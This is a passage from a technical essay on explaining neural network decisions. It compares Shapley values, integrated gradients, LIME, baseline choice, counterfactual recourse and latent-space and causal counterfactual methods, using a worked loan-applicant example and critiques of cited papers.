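The width can determine the sign of a score. Suppose a network with one feature computes f(x) = x³ − 3x, and we want to explain its output at x = 0, where the slope is −3. We can draw the variations from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, which has the same effect as weighting them. With enough draws and no penalty, the fitted coefficient is the average slope of f over that distribution, which is 3s² − 3. This is −2.25 when s is 0.5, zero when s is 1, and 9 when s is 2. So the same feature can seem to lower the output, have no effect or raise it, and each score is a correct summary of the network over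 the neighbourhood used.

LIME fits g to the probability of a class, but g is linear and can output values that are not probabilities, such as 1.3. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses fitting g to the network's logits (its scores before they become probabilities) instead. This removes the mismatch, but the coefficients then no longer describe changes in the probability. Because LIME varies the input randomly, two runs can give different scores for the same input, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty.

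### Shapley values and integrated gradients

Shapley values handle redundancy by removing features in every combination. Let v(T) be the output when the features in the set T keep their actual values and replacements stand in for the rest. With n features, the score of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T)] / (n · C(n−1, |T|))

where the sum runs over all sets T that don't contain j, and C(n−1, |T|) is the number of such sets of the same size as T. This is the same as adding the features one at a time in a random order and averaging what j contributes when its turn comes.

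Nora has an income of 40, a debt of 20 and a score of −20, and the baseline values are zero. If her income is added first, it raises the score from −30 to 10, a gain of 40. If it is added after her debt, it raises the score from −40 to −20, a gain of 20. Her income's attribution is the average of these gains, 30. Her debt lowers the score by 10 if it is added first and by 30 if it is added second, so its attribution is −20.

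With 20 features there are over a million sets, so programs approximate the Shapley values. KernelSHAP fits a linear model, as LIME does, but with different weights. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the weight of a set of t features out of n as (n − 1) / (C(n, t) · t · (n − t)). With ten features, a set of one or nine gets 70 times the weight of a set of five. An input that keeps only one of its ten actual values therefore gets the same weight as one that keeps nine, whereas LIME's kernel would give it much less.

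Integrated gradients needs access to the network's gradients. It moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x and gives feature i the score

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at several points along the line. The formula also works on activations inside a network. For Nora, again starting from zeros, each extra $1,000 of income adds one point throughout. Each extra $1,000 of debt subtracts one point in the first half of the line and two in the second half, where her debt is above $10,000. Her income scores 40 and her debt scores 20 × (−1.5) = −30.

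| Method | Baseline (income, debt) | Score for income | Score for debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, as a difference | 0, 0 | 20 | −30 |
| Shapley values | 0, 0 | 30 | −20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0, 0 | 40 | −30 |
| All three | 50, 10 | −10 | −20 |

Shapley values and integrated gradients follow different paths between the same two endpoints here. One Shapley path passes through an applicant with $20,000 of debt and no income, whose surplus the network cuts off at zero. Integrated gradients follows a straight line that doesn't pass through that applicant. With the baseline at an income of 50 and a debt of 10, the three methods agree, because the network is linear between that baseline and Nora. This change of baseline also turns the score for income from positive to negative under all three methods.

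Shapley values and integrated gradients are both complete, meaning their scores add up to the difference between the outputs on the actual input and the baseline. In the first case this difference is 10, but the occlusion scores add up to −10.

Janzing and colleagues restate a theorem about methods with this property. It applies to methods that also meet three conditions: they are linear (explaining a weighted sum of two networks gives the same weighted sum of scores), they give zero to features the network ignores, and they depend only on the function the network computes. Any such method must be a weighted average of methods that each follow some path from baseline to input. The straight line is the only single path that always gives two features equal scores when the network treats them alike and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline. This is a reason to prefer a straight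 path, but the theorem assumes that a baseline has already been chosen.

### Counterfactual inputs as baselines

Integrated gradients multiplies each feature's average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value. A feature that equals its baseline value therefore scores zero, however much the network relies on it. If the baseline is a black image, the black parts of a Doberman score zero. As alternatives, researchers have tried using black and white baselines together, blurred copies of the input, noise, and images from the training data.

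Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, build the baseline from a counterfactual input. They pick a reference image x^r that belongs to another class and look for the change δ that minimises

‖h(x + δ) − h(x^r)‖²

where h gives the activations of the network's second-to-last layer. The search starts from the actual image and takes small steps down the gradient. Its endpoint becomes the baseline, and its curved trail becomes the path for the integration.

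Similarity is now something the network has learned, so two images are alike if they produce similar activations in that layer, whatever their pixels look like. Zhuo and Ge want a baseline that the network assigns to the other class, that relates to the actual image and that lies near real data, and they claim that theirs meets all three requirements. The method does not adequately support the third claim, because nothing in the quantity it minimises favours realistic images. Zhuo and Ge acknowledge that the optimisation follows adversarial attacks, except that it does not keep the result close to the original image.

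### The network as a causal model

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, treat a network as a structural model in Pearl's sense, with equations for its units. Substituting the hidden units' equations into one another leaves a model in which the output depends directly on the inputs. The attribution of feature i at the value α is its average causal effect,

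E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baselineᵢ

Here do(xᵢ = α) means setting the feature to α by intervention, and E is the average output as the other features vary. The baseline is the average of the same quantity over all values of α in the feature's range, treated as equally likely unless the user has better information about their distribution. To avoid running the network on the whole dataset for every α, the method approximates the first term by the output at an average input plus a correction based on the curvature of f and the covariances between features.

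Chattopadhyay and colleagues compare their method with integrated gradients on the function y = ab, with a baseline of 2 for both features. Integrated gradients scores a at about 3.5 for the input (3, 5) and about 51 for (3, 100). The researchers call this misleading because only b has changed. Their own method scores a by the average causal effect of its value across the dataset, so a gets the same score in both cases. However, adding one to a raises the output by 5 in the first case and by 100 in the second, so the higher score from integrated gradients reflects a real difference.

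Chattopadhyay and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one entry at a time, to classify sequences by their first three entries. Integrated gradients gave the third entry a positive score, while their method gave it a causal score of zero. The zero seems right, because replacing that entry with random noise changed none of a million predictions. However, the second entry had a higher causal score than the first (about 0.7 against 0.48), even though noise in the second changed only 9 predictions and noise in the first changed 1,956. The noise was small, so it may have tested a narrower range of values than the causal score averages over.

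The calculation for non-recurrent networks assumes that the input features do not cause one another, though they may share causes. Setting one feature therefore does not change the distribution of the others.

### Independent or conditional replacement

There is a long dispute over whether Shapley values should replace missing features in the same way. With independent replacement, v(T) averages the output over values of the missing features drawn from the whole dataset. With conditional replacement, it averages only over values that occur together with the known ones. In symbols, the two are

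- independent: v(T) = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]
- conditional: v(T) = E[f(X) | X_T = x_T]

Suppose the network computes f(x) = x₁ and ignores x₂. Let both features be normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let their correlation be 0.8. We want to explain the output at x₁ = x₂ = 2. If we know only x₂, independent replacement gives x₁ an average value of 0, while conditional replacement gives it an average value of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

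| Known features | v, independent | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

Under independent replacement, x₁ contributes 2 whether it comes first or second, so the scores are (2, 0). Under conditional replacement, x₁ contributes 2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, an average of 1.2. x₂ contributes 1.6 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, an average of 0.8. The scores are then (1.2, 0.8), and x₂ receives 40 per cent of the total even though the network does not use it.

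Janzing and colleagues think this makes conditional replacement wrong. They distinguish an applicant's real features from the numbers entered into the program. Typing a different income into Nora's form doesn't change the debt entry. Intervening on some inputs therefore leaves the others with their ordinary joint distribution, which gives exactly the independent formula. The argument needs no causal model of the world, because it assumes only that the inputs cause the output.

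Under conditional replacement, x₂ can get credit even though f ignores it, because learning x₂ changes v. Shapley values give zero to any feature that contributes nothing, but Janzing and colleagues explain that this guarantee applies to contributions to v, not to f.

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the widely used SHAP software, defined v as a conditional average and treated independent draws as an approximation that was easier to compute. If Janzing and colleagues are right, independent draws give better explanations than the conditional average, and researchers who estimate that average more accurately are making the explanations worse.

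Independent replacement can create unrealistic combinations of feature values. Among real cases with x₁ = 2, 95 per cent have an x₂ between about 0.4 and 2.8, but only a third of independent draws land in that range. This is harmless for f(x) = x₁, because the output doesn't depend on x₂. But a trained network may produce almost anything on combinations absent from its training data, and the average includes those outputs.

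The two sides' disagreement is clear in the extreme case where x₁ and x₂ are always equal in real data. Three networks that compute x₁, x₂ and their average then give the same output on every real input. For the input (2, 2), independent replacement gives scores of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) respectively, while conditional replacement gives (1, 1) for all three. Someone debugging a network needs to know which features it reads, and only independent replacement shows that. This matters little to someone who wants to know how decisions vary across the population, because all three networks give the same output for any given person.

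*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a related debate over whether a feature should get credit for indirect influence. Adler and colleagues see it as an advantage if a method can credit a feature that affects the output only through its relation to other features. An auditor might want this when a lender's network ignores race but uses postcode, which can be a proxy for race. Merrick and Taly consider such credit paradoxical. Kumar and colleagues find serious problems on both sides, because conditional replacement also requires a model of how the features are related, and errors in that model affect the scores.

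*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another option, which is to set the known features by intervention in a causal model of the features. In the running example, if x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 2 raises the average of x₁ to 1.6 and the scores are (1.2, 0.8). If x₁ causes x₂, or a third factor causes both, setting x₂ doesn't change x₁ and the scores are (2, 0). All three causal structures fit the same correlation, so the dataset alone isn't enough to tell which is correct.

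I don't expect a better estimator to end this dispute. Replacing features independently is the right way to find out which inputs the program responds to, if the question includes its behaviour on strange inputs.

### Retraining after removal

Retraining a network is one way to test a removal method without showing the network unfamiliar inputs. A remove-and-retrain test takes the features that an attribution method ranks highest, replaces them throughout the dataset, and trains a new network on the modified data. If accuracy falls a lot, those features carried information that the remaining ones could not supply.

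Zhuo and Ge report such a test on a benchmark of synthetic data, where higher scores are better. A random ranking scored 0.332, KernelSHAP 0.340, integrated gradients with a zero baseline 0.356, and integrated gradients with baselines from the training data 0.365. Their own method scored highest, at 0.377. The gaps are small, even between the random ranking and the best method, so these results are weak evidence for any particular baseline.

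Another problem is that retraining measures how much information a feature adds to the others, which is closer to what conditional replacement measures, and it does so with a different network from the one we wanted to explain. In the example with f(x) = x₁, the network retrained without x₁ predicts 0.8x₂ and recovers 64 per cent of the variance, so accuracy falls less than the first network's complete dependence on x₁ would suggest.

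### What scores leave open about nearby inputs

Nora's income received an attribution of 30 against one baseline and −10 against another, even though earning slightly more would raise her score in either case. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for any complete and linear method, a user who sees only the attributions can't reliably tell how the network behaves near the input.

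A scoring method is complete here if its scores add up to the network's output f(x) minus the average output over the baseline distribution. It is linear if, when a network adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole network. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions.

The theorem assumes that the baseline distribution gives some probability to values of the feature outside the interval the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible networks includes functions that behave in any of the ways being tested inside the interval and continue outside it in straight-line pieces. Networks built from max(0, ·) units, like Nora's, can represent such functions if they are large enough.

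To see how the proof works, consider networks whose output depends only on income. By linearity and completeness, the attribution for Nora's income must equal her output, f(40), minus the average output over the baseline. Suppose her output is 0, and half the baseline applicants earn 20 and half earn 80. If the network outputs −20 for both groups, her income gets an attribution of 20. If it outputs 20 for both, her income gets −20. In either case, the output could rise, fall or stay flat between incomes of 35 and 45, with straight pieces connecting it to the outputs at 20 and 80, so any attribution is compatible with any local behaviour.

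Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test. A user applies some rule to the scores to decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. Sensitivity is the chance that the rule detects the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance that it recognises the first, each taken for the least favourable network. The theorem says that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

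A user who ignores the scores and flips a coin does equally well. SHAP and integrated gradients meet the theorem's requirements, and the theorem is about what users cannot learn from the scores of methods that meet them. Sarpong and Commey misdescribe it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements.

Worst cases can be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examine averages. They consider functions of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and baselines where the average of xⁿ lies between a half and one. They prove that at x = 1 the sign of a complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

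Their experiments used five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 inputs per network. To find the correct answers for their tests, they made 20 copies of each input, changing one feature by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction. In the recourse test, the attribution had to show whether raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it. In the test for spurious features, the size of the attribution had to show whether changing the feature affected the output more than changing any one of 80 per cent of the other features.

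SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing across 40 decision thresholds in almost all the tests. For integrated gradients, a baseline of zeros generally did worse than one with every feature at its minimum, and Bilodeau and colleagues see no way to know this in advance without strong knowledge of the data and network. The plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to random guessing. The LIME tests used a narrow neighbourhood, with a variance of 0.1 per feature, which suits a question about small changes.

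The theorem does not apply to linear networks, where the scores reveal the local behaviour, or to the plain gradient, which is always reliable for small enough changes. Where the theorem does apply, the scores are still true. An attribution of −10 for Nora's income correctly compares her with the average applicant, but reading it as advice about a raise would be a mistake.

To give advice, we can run the network directly on nearby inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for networks whose output changes no faster than a known rate L. Suppose we use n random trials to check whether changing one feature by up to δ can move the output by ε. This test never gives a false positive, and it detects a real effect with probability at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials give a detection probability of at least 92 per cent. The number of trials needed grows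 exponentially with the number of features changed together. For ten pixels, a detection rate above 90 per cent requires about 20,000 trials.

### Recourse and continuity

In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that under mild conditions there is always some continuous function f for which no attribution can meet two reasonable demands. To give useful advice, the attribution should point in a direction that gets the person a good enough result within a distance δ, whenever such a direction exists. It should also be continuous, so that people with nearly identical inputs don't receive very different explanations.

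Even for a function as simple as f(x) = x², a continuous attribution can fail to show which way to change the input. Suppose someone wants to raise the output by 1 and can move x by at most 2. If x is below −0.75, only moving left works, so the attribution must be negative. If x is above 0.75, only moving right works, so it must be positive. Between these values either direction works, but a continuous attribution has to be zero somewhere in that range, and at that point it gives the person no direction.

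Fokkema and colleagues give the example of a program that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For a picture with almost no contrast, making the background either darker or lighter would help. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave every pixel a value of zero. LIME, with the person and the background as its two regions, gave every pixel a large positive value, and SHAP gave every pixel a barely visible negative one. None of these maps shows the user how to increase the contrast.

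Nearest counterfactuals always satisfy the first demand, so for some networks they cannot be continuous. If a network rejects everything inside a circle, the nearest accepted input lies straight outwards from the centre. Two applicants on opposite sides of the centre get opposite advice, however close together they are. The advice jumps where there is a tie between equally near accepted inputs, the case on which Stalnaker and Lewis disagreed. Exact ties are rare under straight-line distance, but Fokkema and colleagues point out that many people may be close to one.

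The conflict disappears if the accepted inputs form a convex region, where the straight line between any two of them stays inside the region. Each rejected input then has a single nearest accepted one, which moves continuously as the input moves. The applications approved by the small network at Nora's lender form a convex region, but those approved by a larger network may not. Fokkema and colleagues also suggest reporting the whole set of directions that would work. This makes continuity easier to achieve, because an option can enter or leave the set without replacing all the others.

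## Keeping the altered input realistic

The nearest counterfactual may be an unrealistic input, such as a student with a grade average of −1.6 or a photograph with faint speckle. Later methods therefore try to keep the altered input plausible, and each approach introduces a new measure of distance between inputs. Some methods penalise inputs in regions with little data, or change the input only along paths through regions with plenty of data. Others search the latent space of a generative model, or use a causal model of how the features depend on one another.

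### Staying close to the data

The most direct fix adds a term to the objective, so that the search minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) − β log p(x′)

Here p(x′) is the density of the data around x′, and β sets the weight given to realism. An input in a sparse region now has a high penalty even if it is close to x.

Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, trace the problem to what the usual objective assumes about counterfactuals. For a linear model, minimising squared error plus squared straight-line distance is the same as finding the most probable point under a distribution that combines the desired output with a bell curve centred on x. The rest of the data has no effect on that bell curve. Williams and colleagues instead treat the actual input and its counterfactual as two correlated draws from the same data distribution.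 If the data are normally distributed with mean μ and covariance matrix Λ⁻¹, and α (between 0 and 1) is the correlation between the draws, the objective becomes

x′ᵀΛx′ − 2x′ᵀΛ((1 − α)μ + αx) + γ‖y′ − f(x′)‖

Up to a constant, the first two terms are a squared Mahalanobis distance. This is the distance used in the linear case, with the inverse covariance as the matrix M, so a change counts for less in directions in which the data vary a lot. However, it is measured from x′ to a point between x and the average input, not to x itself. Suppose the average applicant earns 50 and owes 10. With α = 0.5, the search measures distance from an application with an income of 45 and a debt of 15, halfway between Nora's and the average. With α = 0.2, it measures from an income of 48 and a debt of 12, which the lender would approve. An unusual applicant's own application therefore has a nonzero distance,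 and the search pulls her towards the average even on features that don't affect the decision.

For normally distributed data, −log p(x′) is half the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean, plus a constant. Expanding the squares shows that the new objective is equivalent to the density penalty if d(x, x′) is also a squared Mahalanobis distance, with β = 2 corresponding to α = 0.5. Williams and colleagues report that adding a density penalty to the usual straight-line objective does not solve the problem, so using the covariance to measure distance from x seems to be what matters.

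Williams and colleagues put their distance measure into four existing methods and ran each on four tabular datasets. They measured realism as the share of each counterfactual's five nearest neighbours in the data that had the desired label. This share rose in all 16 comparisons, though not always by much. For Wachter's method on census data it went from 6 to 12 per cent, so most neighbours still had the old label. On home-equity credit data, the same method made an average of 6.9 unnecessary changes per counterfactual (changes that could be undone without losing the new class), up from 1.8. They explain that the main direction of variation in this dataset had little effect on the classifier's output, so the search moved along minor directions and changed many features at once.

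FACE, a method by Poyiadzi and colleagues, restricts the search to real cases. It links each data point to its nearest neighbours and follows the links until it reaches a point with the desired label. It measures distance along these links, so two applicants on opposite sides of an empty region can be far apart even if the straight line between them is short. In the census benchmark, 61 per cent of the neighbours of FACE's counterfactuals had the desired label, but the counterfactuals were over 200 times as far from the original input as those from Wachter's method.

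In an online survey by Williams and colleagues, participants had no significant preference among FACE, DiCE and the new method on credit or census data. On a synthetic lung cancer dataset, they preferred DiCE to FACE, although DiCE does not use the data distribution. The researchers had expected people to prefer the more plausible explanations.

### Searching the latent space of a generative model

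Density is hard to estimate for images, so many methods use a generative model, which learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data. One kind, the variational autoencoder (VAE), consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, its latent code z, and the decoder g turns a code back into an input. The search can then change the code instead of the pixels:

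minimise ‖z′ − z‖ subject to f(g(z′)) = y′

Every candidate is an output of the decoder, and the new distance is the straight-line distance between codes. But equal steps in the latent space can change the input by very different amounts. Suppose a decoder has two latent coordinates, z₁ and z₂, and computes income as exp(z₁) and debt as z₂ exp(z₁), so that z₂ is debt as a share of income. Adding 0.1 to z₂ raises Nora's debt by $4,000, but it raises the debt of someone who earns ten times as much by $40,000.

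The pull-back distance corrects for this by measuring a latent step by the change it makes in the decoded input. Let J be the Jacobian of the decoder, the matrix of rates at which each decoded feature changes with each latent coordinate. A small step Δz changes the decoded input by about JΔz, and the squared length of that change is

Δzᵀ JᵀJ Δz

At Nora's code, J has rows (40, 0) and (20, 40), so JᵀJ has rows (2000, 800) and (800, 1600). A step of 0.1 in z₁ has a squared length of 0.01 × 2000 = 20. This matches the change in her income and debt, which rise by about 4 and 2, since 4² + 2² = 20. For codes that are further apart, the distance is the length of the shortest path between them, called a geodesic.

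The two distances lead to different advice for Nora. The nearest approved application by straight-line latent distance has an income of about 42.3 and a debt of 11.2. The nearest by pull-back distance has an income of 44 and a debt of 12, the same as in the straight-line search on the original features. This decoder can produce any positive income with any debt, so pulling the distance back through it recovers the distance on its outputs. The pull-back therefore still depends on how someone chose to weigh a dollar of income against a dollar of debt. It makes the result more realistic only when the decoder cannot produce every input, or when the distance also accounts for where the decoder is unreliable.

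Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, include both. Their decoder outputs a mean μ(z) and an uncertainty σ(z), which they design to be small near the codes of training examples and large elsewhere. The matrix for measuring steps is

M(z) = JμᵀJμ + JσᵀJσ

where Jμ and Jσ are the Jacobians of the mean and the uncertainty. Steps towards empty regions are long because the uncertainty rises quickly there. At each step, the search moves the code in the direction −M(z)⁻¹∇ℓ, where ℓ measures how far the classifier's output is from the desired class. This is the M⁻¹w of the linear case, with a matrix that now varies from place to place.

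Pegios and colleagues tested this by generating points on a wavy surface in three dimensions, with a hole in the middle, and training a VAE with a two-dimensional latent space on them. Searches that used straight-line latent distance crossed the hole, while those that used M(z) went around it.

The classifier-guided version changes how the method measures the decoded input. Let h(x) be the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer and J_h the Jacobian of h. A small change in x then has squared length Δxᵀ J_hᵀJ_h Δx, and pulling this back through the decoder gives

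JμᵀJ_hᵀJ_hJμ + JσᵀJ_hᵀJ_hJσ

Similarity now depends on the classifier's activations, as in Zhuo and Ge's search for a baseline. A large change to the input has zero length if it doesn't affect the last hidden layer's activations, whereas in the first version its full length would count.

On census records of 7,859 people, straight-line latent search ended at an average distance of 0.33 from the nearest training record after 100 steps, compared with 0.06 for the pull-back search and 0.07 for the classifier-guided version. All three changed the predicted class in at least 95 per cent of cases. Some of the gap arose because the straight-line search went further past the decision boundary, but Pegios and colleagues report that their searches also stayed closer to the data at equal confidence. Penalising the distance between the decoded input and the original reduced the straight-line figure to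 0.13, so the new geometry isn't needed for much of the benefit. On a credit dataset, the average distances were 0.026 and 0.021, and the pull-back search changed the class less often (92 per cent against 100).

### Distance to the boundary and distance to the data

In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) searched for counterfactuals among a network's activations without decoding them. They kept pretrained networks for images, text or both fixed and trained a linear classifier on the activations. For each input, the search moved the activation z towards the runner-up class, the target, within a fixed radius and number of steps. They then related the search's success to the distance to the decision boundary, estimated as the gap between the top two class scores divided by the length of that gap's gradient. They also related it to local data support,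 measured as the distance from z to the 20th nearest example of the target class.

Two image networks differed by one percentage point in accuracy on handwritten digits but by 65 points in how often the search succeeded. Retraining only the linear classifier from new random starting weights could change the success rate a lot, even with the same activations. For film reviews with the language model BERT, the rate varied by 33 points while accuracy stayed the same to two decimal places. Distance to the boundary predicted success far better than accuracy did, and adding local data support improved the prediction further.

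The first of these predictors is not very surprising, because a search with a fixed radius cannot reach a boundary outside that radius. The search also follows the gradient of the target class's score, which for a linear classifier is its weights for that class. A classifier with smaller weights therefore moves the activation less at each step, so some of the differences between retrained classifiers may come from the size of their weights rather than the location of their boundaries. The finding about data support is more useful here, because some searches changed the class but ended far from any example of the new class.

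Gemou and colleagues also tried a penalty on sparse regions that avoids estimating a density. It adds the average squared distance to the k nearest target-class examples u:

(1/k) Σ ‖z − u‖²

In one example, the plain search failed to turn an 8 into a 3 and ended 11.32 away from the nearest 3. The penalised search succeeded and ended 6.06 away, but it also used a step size and radius adapted to the dataset, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement. Gemou and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic activation may not correspond to any realistic input.

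### Attributions along realistic paths

Integrated gradients also passes through unrealistic inputs, because the straight line from a black image to a photograph consists of dimmed copies of the photograph. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, replace it with a path through the latent space of a VAE. They choose the path γ(t) between the codes of the baseline and the image that has the smallest length

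L = ∫₀¹ √(γ′(t)ᵀ JᵀJ γ′(t)) dt

where γ′(t) is the rate at which the code changes. They decode the path into a series of images and integrate the classifier's gradients along it, so the scores are still complete. In their example of a dog, the nose appears first and the rest of the face develops around it, whereas on the straight line every pixel brightens in proportion.

The resulting attributions were more stable. Zaher and colleagues measured how much an attribution could change when the image changed slightly. On pet photographs, this sensitivity was 0.87 for integrated gradients and 0.17 for their method, and on flowers it was 0.74 and 0.21. They also altered images so that integrated gradients would produce the attribution map of an unrelated image. With one of the pet classifiers, the similarity between the maps before and after this attack was 0.43 for integrated gradients and 0.87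 for their method. The attack targeted the straight path used by integrated gradients, so the result does not show how well their method would resist an attack designed against it.

A larger problem is that Zaher and colleagues trained their classifiers on the VAE's reconstructions of the photographs, so those classifiers never learned from any detail that the VAE removes. A classifier trained on the original photographs might use such details, and a path through reconstructions would miss them. Zaher and colleagues also added plain black and white images to the VAE's training data so that it could reproduce the usual baselines, which means that these images count as realistic because they were added to the dataset.

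### Overwriting a feature or changing its background

A causal model can rule out combinations of features that a distance measure that treats each feature separately would allow. Suppose Nora's debt is half her income plus a background term for her other reasons to borrow, and her income depends only on its own background term. If her income is 40 and her debt is 20, the background term is 40 for income and 0 for debt.

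Overwriting, Pearl's procedure, sets Nora's debt to 10 and leaves her income at 40, so the lender approves the loan. Backtracking keeps both equations and changes the background terms to produce a debt of 10. The smallest such change, in straight-line distance, lowers the income term by 4 and the other term by 8. Nora then earns 36 and owes 10, and the lender rejects her with a score of −4. So "if Nora had owed $10,000, she would have got the loan" is true under overwriting and false under backtracking, even though the network and causal model are the same.

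Causal recourse, an earlier method by Karimi and colleagues, looks for the cheapest set of features to overwrite and recomputes everything that depends on them. With n features there are 2ⁿ sets to consider. Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025), in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations*, avoid this by searching for the input x′ that gives the desired output and minimises

d_X(x, x′) + λ d_U(u, u′)

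where u and u′ are the background terms that produce x and x′. For d_X they add up the absolute changes in the features, and for d_U they use straight-line distance, in both cases after dividing by standard deviations. Setting λ to zero gives the ordinary nearest counterfactual, and a very large λ leaves only the background distance. In Nora's case, straight-line distance on the background terms leads to an income of 40 and a debt of 10. Earning more would not help her, because each extra $1,000 brings $500 of debt, which costs her the point that the income gained.

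Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to a 24-year-old woman whom a model had classified as high-risk. In the causal model, gender and age affect the size of the loan, which affects the repayment period.

| Distance minimised | Age | Loan | Months to repay | Monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (actual application) | 24 | $4,308 | 48 | $90 |
| Inputs only | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 | $131 |
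| Both, λ = 1 | 24 | $4,087 | 33.0 | $124 |
| Both, λ = 1.2 | 24 | $3,736 | 33.3 | $112 |
| Background terms only | 27.2 | $2,727 | 35.7 | $76 |

Causal recourse gave the same answer as the search on inputs only, which makes sense because nothing in the causal model depends on the repayment period. Fatemi and colleagues argue that their combined distance is more practical because it raises the monthly payment less. By that standard the background distance is better, since its payment is the closest to the original $90, but she would have to be three years older. The result also depends heavily on λ, and nothing in the data determines its value. Raising it from 1 to 1.2 takes another $351 off the loan.

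The method assumes that someone knows the causal equations and can recover the background terms from the features. Fatemi and colleagues estimated linear equations from German credit data, and when they added noise to the coefficients, the recommended loan varied between $3,572 and $3,839. They demonstrated the method on two applicants and a logistic regression, and left neural networks to future work.

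### Explaining the generator instead of the classifier

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that using a generative model means explaining one black box with another. If a counterfactual brain scan contains a smooth bright mass, the classifier may rely on such masses, or the generator may be unable to produce anything else that would change the class.

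The linear case shows how a generator can hide what a classifier uses. If the classifier's score is w·x and the decoder has Jacobian J, the latent search follows the gradient Jᵀw. Suppose a second classifier has weights w + n, where n is a speckle pattern that no latent step can produce, so that Jᵀn = 0. The gradient is then the same for both classifiers, and so is the search from any given code, even though a slightly noisy scan would change only the second classifier's output. In general, a latent search cannot distinguish two networks that give the same output on every input the decoder can produce.

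One could reply that speckle never occurs in real scans, so a network's reliance on it affects no patient. This repeats the dispute over independent and conditional replacement. The reply is reasonable when advising someone whose data are ordinary, but weak when auditing a network that will receive scans from new machines. It also assumes that the decoder can produce everything that appears in real scans, but VAEs tend to blur fine detail and may lose a rare sign of disease.

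A generator can also make changes that aren't needed to alter the classifier's output. In the benchmark by Williams and colleagues, a method that searches a VAE's latent space made 9.1 unnecessary changes per counterfactual on census data, compared with 4.9 for Wachter's method. The figures were 9.4 and 7.6 on one credit dataset, and almost the same as each other on a dataset about rice. Someone who treats every difference between the original and the counterfactual as a reason for the decision will therefore include some that didn't influence it.

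Kelly and colleagues avoid the generator by using pixel values from real images. To explain why a classifier reported no tumour in a scan, they take the nearest scan, by straight-line distance, in which it did report one. They have already identified a minimal set of pixels in that scan that is enough for the classifier to report a tumour when the rest of the scan is blank. The algorithm places a small rectangle on the original scan, at the centre of that set, and gradually moves the pixel values inside it towards values from the set. If the class does not change, it tries a larger rectangle.

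They tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 images of skin lesions. They compared it with a GAN, which learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, and a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise. The best version of their method changed the class of 85 per cent of the brain scans and 67 per cent of the skin images while staying within fairly tight limits on visual distance. The two generators' images were generally much further from the originals, although on skin images they succeeded more often once the limits were looser. The GAN's images were also far more alike than the originals were, which suggests it had learned one transformation and applied it to everything.

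These results favour the new method partly because it searches for small changes and stops as soon as the class changes. Kelly and colleagues do not require the altered scan to look like disease, because an auditor needs to find harmless-looking changes that produce a diagnosis of cancer. They have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful. Their method also makes a similarity assumption, because it identifies the important pixels by covering the others with a baseline value, typically zero.

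Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, respond to the objection by training the generator and classifier as one model. The model learns a typical latent code for each class and classifies an input by how close its code is to each of these, taking account of how much the codes vary. For two classes with equal variation, the score is a linear function wᵀz + b, so a counterfactual needs no search. Moving the code in a fixed direction v by

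κ = (δ − wᵀz − b) / (wᵀv)

gives any desired score δ, and the decoder turns the new code into an image. Because the classifier works on the latent code itself, it cannot depend on anything that the encoder leaves out. But this explains only classifiers built in this way, and a hospital that already uses a different network would have to replace it to get such explanations.

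## Copying activations from one run into another

Kelly and colleagues kept their altered brain scans close to real ones by copying pixel values from another scan. Activation patching similarly copies values, but inside the network, from the source run into the target run. The network produces the copied activation on at least one input, though there may be no input on which it produces that activation together with the target run's other activations.

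### Three runs on two prompts

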